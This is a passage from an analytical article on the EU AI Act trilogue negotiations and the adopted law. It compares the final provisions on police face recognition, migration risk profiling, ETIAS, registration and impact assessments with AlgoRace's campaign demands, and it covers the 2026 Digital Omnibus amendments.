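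France, Germany and Italy, three of the largest member states, then put the timetable in doubt. On 28 November elDiario.es reported that they were asking to cut back the regulation, which the newspaper called Spain's big bet in the EU. In a joint paper, the three countries called for developers of foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Ouled, who cites the article, writes that civil-society organisations saw the resistance as a defence of the big technology companies and of governments' own interest in avoiding transparency and control over the AI they use.

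The paper on foundation models does not support the second charge, because it had little to do with border guards or police cameras. But the dispute over models like ChatGPT did affect AlgoRace's cause indirectly, because Spain now had to settle it in the same few weeks, and with the same governments, as the dispute over police AI.

On 29 November, 16 organisations wrote to the governments' representatives in the Council. *Council risks failing human rights in the EU AI Act Trialogues* (2023), from the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), accuses the Council of refusing to address critical human rights issues and urges it to reconsider its stance on predictive policing, biometric surveillance, migration, national security and the exemptions for police. ENAR had signed AlgoRace's letter in May, but AlgoRace is not known to have signed the November letter.

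The final trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December and ended a few minutes before midnight on Friday 8 December. En Segundos, a Dominican news site, reported more than 35 hours of negotiations, while The Diplomat in Spain reported 38. Artigas travelled to Brussels to lead the Council's team. The last obstacles were biometric surveillance and its use by the police, issues on which AlgoRace and its allies had been pressing Spain since May.

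During the negotiations, 70 organisations and 34 experts sent the negotiators a letter headed "Do not trade away our rights!", according to Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). The list of signatories in EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) includes Algorights but not AlgoRace. The signatories argued that no deal was worth legitimising dangerous and discriminatory police AI. They noted that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the EU's data protection authorities backed Parliament's position on the bans.

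Parliament entered the negotiations with a long list of AI uses it wanted to prohibit. According to En Segundos, the Council pressed to move some of them to the high-risk category, and the deal allowed live biometric surveillance in public places for certain purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims or stopping a specific terrorist threat. Because Spain was speaking for the Council, it is unclear from the outcome how much of this the Spanish government itself wanted and how much it was relaying on the Council's behalf.

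Artigas defended the change, saying that moving a use to the high-risk category "does not mean that people can do whatever they want" because strict safeguards apply, such as a prior court order and an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights.

A court order is a serious safeguard because it makes the police give reasons to someone outside the force before they act, and leaves a decision that others can examine later. But the Act requires outside authorisation for remote biometric identification, not for high-risk systems in general, so a border guard can consult an AI risk score on a traveller without asking a judge. AlgoRace and its allies had asked for the impact assessment in addition to the bans, and Artigas was now offering it as a reason to accept fewer bans.

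Her stronger argument would have been that if the talks failed, Belgium would inherit them in January, with European elections due in June, and the EU might be left with no AI law for some time. Campaigners who thought a bad law worse than none had no reason to accept this argument, but Ouled, who considered the Act worth having despite its gaps, had more reason to accept it.

Artigas said she was very proud of what she called the world's first international regulation of AI. CECU's *El Reglamento de IA no protegerá adecuadamente a las personas consumidoras* (2023) called the result disappointing, but noted that the final text had not yet been published and that many technical meetings were still to come.

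## How does the final law compare with AlgoRace's demands, and how did it judge the result?

The adopted AI Act fully met one of the 15 demands compared below, partly met nine and did not meet the other five. Demands marked "Drafted" come from the open letter of May 2023, which AlgoRace helped write. Those marked "Signed" come from the statements of December 2022 and July 2023, which AlgoRace signed but other organisations wrote.

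| Demand | AlgoRace's role | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban crime prediction | Drafted | Bans predicting that a person will offend from a profile or personality traits alone | Partly met |
| Ban live remote biometric identification (RBI) in public | Drafted | Bans police use, with exceptions | Partly met |
| Ban RBI on recordings | Drafted | High-risk | Refused |
| Ban emotion recognition | Drafted | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
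| Ban biometric categorisation | Drafted | Bans inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality, with an exception for law enforcement | Partly met |
| Ban manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable situations | Drafted | Bans both if significant harm is likely; covers social and economic situations | Partly met |
| Ban risk profiling in migration | Drafted | High-risk | Refused |
| Ban forecasting used to stop migration; make other migration forecasting high-risk | Drafted the ban, signed the rest | Neither | Refused |
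| Make border surveillance high-risk | Signed | High-risk if it detects people | Met |
| No Article 6 filter | Drafted | Keeps a filter, but not for systems that profile people | Refused |
| Public register of high-risk systems and all public-sector AI | Drafted | Covers high-risk systems, but hides police and migration entries | Partly met |
| Published impact assessments by all deployers of high-risk systems, with affected people taking part | Drafted | Mostly public bodies; participation is optional | Partly met |
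| Rights to an explanation, to complain and to be represented | Drafted | Explanation and complaint, but no general right to representation | Partly met |
| No blanket national security exemption | Signed | Exempts systems used exclusively for national security | Refused |
| Same rules for EU migration databases | Signed | Existing systems must comply by the end of 2030 | Partly met |

Most of the rejected demands concern migration and security, the subjects closest to AlgoRace's own work. The law also makes exceptions for police or border authorities in several of the areas where it partly meets AlgoRace's demands.

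### Policing and face recognition

Article 5 bans AI that assesses a person's risk of offending only if the assessment is based solely on a profile or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and Annex III classifies other predictions about individuals as high-risk. COMPAS, the American reoffending tool, uses criminal history, so a European version would probably be high-risk rather than banned.

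PredPol, an example in AlgoRace's 2022 report, would face lighter restrictions because it scores places and the ban covers predictions about people. Annex III doesn't clearly cover crime maps either. Parliament, one of the law's two co-legislators, had supported a ban on location-based predictions, but the campaigners didn't get it in the final law.

One advantage of the narrower ban is that police can keep AI tools that estimate the danger to a domestic-violence victim. In its law-enforcement examples, the European Commission classes these tools as high-risk and does not let them use the filter, so their providers must test them and examine their data for bias. That seems better than abolishing the Basque questionnaire, if the questionnaire counts as AI at all.

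The exceptions allow police to use live face recognition to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to respond to imminent threats to life or terrorist threats, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use first. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis by several organisations, argues that the Act paves the way for legalising these uses. This is partly right, because the Act lists uses that governments can adopt. But police can't rely on that list unless their own country passes a law allowing them to, and countries can set stricter rules.

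The rules for searching recordings are weaker. Police looking for a particular suspect must request approval within 48 hours, but they don't need it to identify a suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the offence. That exception would often cover running a security camera still against a database to find out who someone is. Article 26 forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person, and police can't make a decision that harms someone based only on a match. These limits give protesters some protection, but much less than the ban AlgoRace wanted.

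### Registration, impact assessments and complaints

AlgoRace lost the argument over the Article 6 filter, which lets providers declare that some systems are not high-risk. But the filter excludes systems that profile people, and most of the systems AlgoRace worried about do so by scoring or sorting individuals.

According to the April 2024 analysis, providers that use the filter don't have to register systems sold to police and migration authorities. Article 49 does appear to cover these systems, but their entries go in a closed section of the database, where the provider doesn't have to state why the system is exempt.

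The impact assessment is closer to what AlgoRace asked for, although few private companies have to do one. The deployer must describe who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what steps it will take if something goes wrong. But as AlgorithmWatch and its co-authors point out, the article doesn't explicitly require the deployer to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Late in the talks, negotiators also dropped the duty to consult outsiders. A city could therefore fill in the form correctly and still run a fraud detector only in its poorest districts, unless another law prohibited it.

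Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person", including an association, complain to national authorities, so the same analysis is too pessimistic in saying that public-interest organisations cannot. AlgoRace could report a suspected breach without first finding a victim. But the Act gave it no right to make the authority act on the complaint, and gave organisations no general right to represent the people affected. EU law on collective actions now covers the AI Act, but it protects consumers, a group that does not include an asylum seeker facing a border guard.

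### A traveller in ETIAS

Suppose an unemployed 22-year-old from Colombia, who doesn't need a visa, applies through ETIAS to visit Madrid. ETIAS checks the application against police and migration databases and against a set of risk indicators. Under the 2018 regulation that created the system, an indicator can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The system approves the trip if nothing matches. Otherwise, officials examine the application, and only they can refuse it.

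The system might also flag the application because visitors with a similar profile have often overstayed. AlgoRace had asked for a ban on this kind of profiling. Lawmakers instead put it in point 7(b) of Annex III, which covers assessments of whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular-migration risk.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* describes almost the same case, a system that flags individuals during travel authorisation using trends and screening rules, and concludes that the provider can't use the filter. The provider of a program that only checks whether an ETIAS form is complete could use it. This guidance isn't binding. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on classification, and in May it was still consulting on the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI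 systems* (2026).

The screening might not count as AI, because ETIAS could apply fixed rules, with no machine learning at that stage. According to the European Commission, if AI works out group risks from past data and an ordinary program applies them to named travellers, the combination is high-risk. But if officials write the indicators without AI and an ordinary program applies them, the AI Act doesn't cover the screening, even though the result could be the same for the Colombian applicant.

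The applicant couldn't look the system up. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, the current text of the registration rules, it is registered in the closed section, which only the Commission and certain national supervisors can open. Even there, the provider doesn't have to say what data the system uses or how it works, and the deployer doesn't have to include a summary of its impact assessment. The access rule also omits the European Data Protection Supervisor, although that office supervises AI used by EU bodies such as Frontex, the border agency that runs the ETIAS central unit.

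The duties also start late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI in the EU's large databases that enters service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. The EU planned to launch ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026. If the launch version used AI to flag risks, it could flag travellers for about four years before the high-risk duties applied. Refused applicants could still appeal under ETIAS's own rules, and data protection law would apply throughout.

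The 2030 date is not very unusual, because other high-risk systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030. The more important difference is that those systems must comply sooner if they are significantly redesigned, while Article 111 has no such rule for the databases. Still, a fixed deadline is better than the Commission's 2021 draft, which could have left existing databases outside the law indefinitely.

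### AlgoRace's verdict and the harsher ones

AlgoRace's only known assessment is in Ouled's 2024 article, where he welcomed the Act's new limits and transparency despite its gaps in areas including security and migration. He said companies disliked these rules and would rather operate without limits or accountability. Citing more than a hundred organisations, he also argued that applying the Act could open the way to further rights.

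The journal published the article in July 2024, two months after the Council adopted the Act, but the article describes France and Germany as still threatening to reject the deal. The ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the text on 2 February 2024, so Ouled probably wrote this passage before then. He was judging a provisional agreement, and AlgoRace is not known to have published a view of the adopted law. His praise for transparency is reasonably convincing for AI that public bodies use in recruitment, for example, but much less so for border control, where the public can't see the register.

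The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024), published on 13 March, the day Parliament approved the Act, was far more critical. It said lawmakers had created a separate legal framework for police, migration and security authorities, and that the exemptions "codify impunity" for surveillance. The joint analysis of 3 April called the partial bans a welcome sign that the EU would draw some red lines, but warned that their loopholes could make other forms of surveillance look legitimate.

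AlgoRace may well have agreed with much of both texts, but there is no record of it endorsing either, so neither can be taken as its opinion. The March statement lists 15 organisations and three researchers as the coalition, including EuroMed Rights, AlgoRace's partner on the border report, but not AlgoRace itself. AlgoRace is also absent from the April list of 11 contributors and their organisations. That list includes Judith Membrives, who contributed for Lafede.cat and Algorights, AlgoRace's earlier partners in the border campaign.

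The two coalitions compared the law with what they had asked for, while Ouled compared it with having no AI law at all, so someone could accept both judgments.

The March statement says the Act's prohibitions "do not extend to the migration context", and the April text says none of them "meaningfully apply" there. This is the coalitions' strongest claim, and it needs more scrutiny.

The March wording is wrong as a description of the law. Article 5 has no general exception for migration authorities. A border agency may not build a face-recognition database by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet. It may not use biometric data to infer a traveller's race either, unless the exception for law enforcement applies. (The April text says the Act bans biometric categorisation at work and in education, but that limit belongs to the ban on emotion recognition.)

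The European Commission also accepts that the bans on social scoring and crime prediction could cover some migration tools. One of its examples is a system that searches a traveller's recent online activity for signs that they intend to migrate irregularly. It would be illegal if it amounted to social scoring or the prohibited kind of crime prediction. Whether the crime prediction ban applies may depend on the country, since unauthorised entry is a crime in Germany but an administrative offence in Spain.

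The word "meaningfully" makes the April version easier to defend. Of the four migration bans in the December 2022 statement, lawmakers adopted only part of one, on biometric categorisation. Even that ban is limited, because the Commission treats software that guesses an asylum seeker's region of origin from speech as high-risk, not banned. Lie detectors at airports are also high-risk. The ban on live face recognition covers only publicly accessible spaces, which do not include border control, according to the Act's recitals. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, writes more generally that many of the Act's bans are qualified and subject to exceptions.

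Both coalitions were also too negative about the high-risk list. They said it left out biometric identification systems in migration, but the Commission interprets it as including face recognition at crossing points. It also includes drones and surveillance towers that alert guards to people approaching a border, so the table counts that demand as met.

AlgoRace was right about forecasting. The law's list of high-risk uses leaves out programs that predict arrivals without identifying anyone, even if a government uses the forecast to close a route. Recital 60 says member states must not use migration AI to evade their duties to refugees or to deny people safe legal routes into the EU, but a recital only helps courts interpret a law and does not create a duty.

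The March statement said governments could exempt any activity they considered relevant to national security. The exemption is narrower than that, because it doesn't cover a system that guards also use for ordinary border control. Its weakness, as the April analysis points out, is that there is no clear procedure for checking a government's claim that a system serves national security.

### The Digital Omnibus and Spain's bill

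The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the Council of the EU (2026), this was because of delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervisors. AlgoRace and its co-drafters had warned in 2023 against relying on standards bodies for questions of rights, and the wait for those bodies later helped delay the Act's protections.

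The postponement applies to impact assessments and to the approval rules for face searches in recordings. For some systems, it is much longer than 16 months. For example, if a border force starts using a new AI lie detector in mid-2027, the original dates would have required it to comply from the first day. Because the duties will now start after the system is already in use, the force and its supplier have until August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design.

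The Omnibus also made smaller changes to points that AlgoRace had contested:

- Providers that use the Article 6 filter no longer have to summarise their reasons in the register. The Commission had proposed ending registration for these systems altogether, so the public still gets more than it might have.
- Deployers can reuse parts of a data protection assessment in their fundamental rights impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office will give them a questionnaire template. This saves work, but makes it easier to treat the assessment as a form to fill in.
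- Equality bodies and other rights watchdogs must now go through the AI supervisor when they use the Act to obtain documents about a system. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company or authority directly.

The two new bans cover AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Under the amending regulation, they apply from 2 December 2026. Neither addresses policing or migration. The Omnibus left the 2030 deadline for the EU's databases unchanged.

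Spain's bill on AI supervision mainly sets out who enforces the Act and how they punish breaches. Under the draft the government approved in March 2025, the Spanish data protection agency would supervise migration and asylum systems linked to the police. That would make it one of the few bodies able to read the closed register. A Spanish law can't open that register to the public or remove the Article 6 filter, because the EU regulation fixes both. But Spanish law could limit police face recognition more strictly than the Act does, or block live use by not giving the national authorisation it requires.
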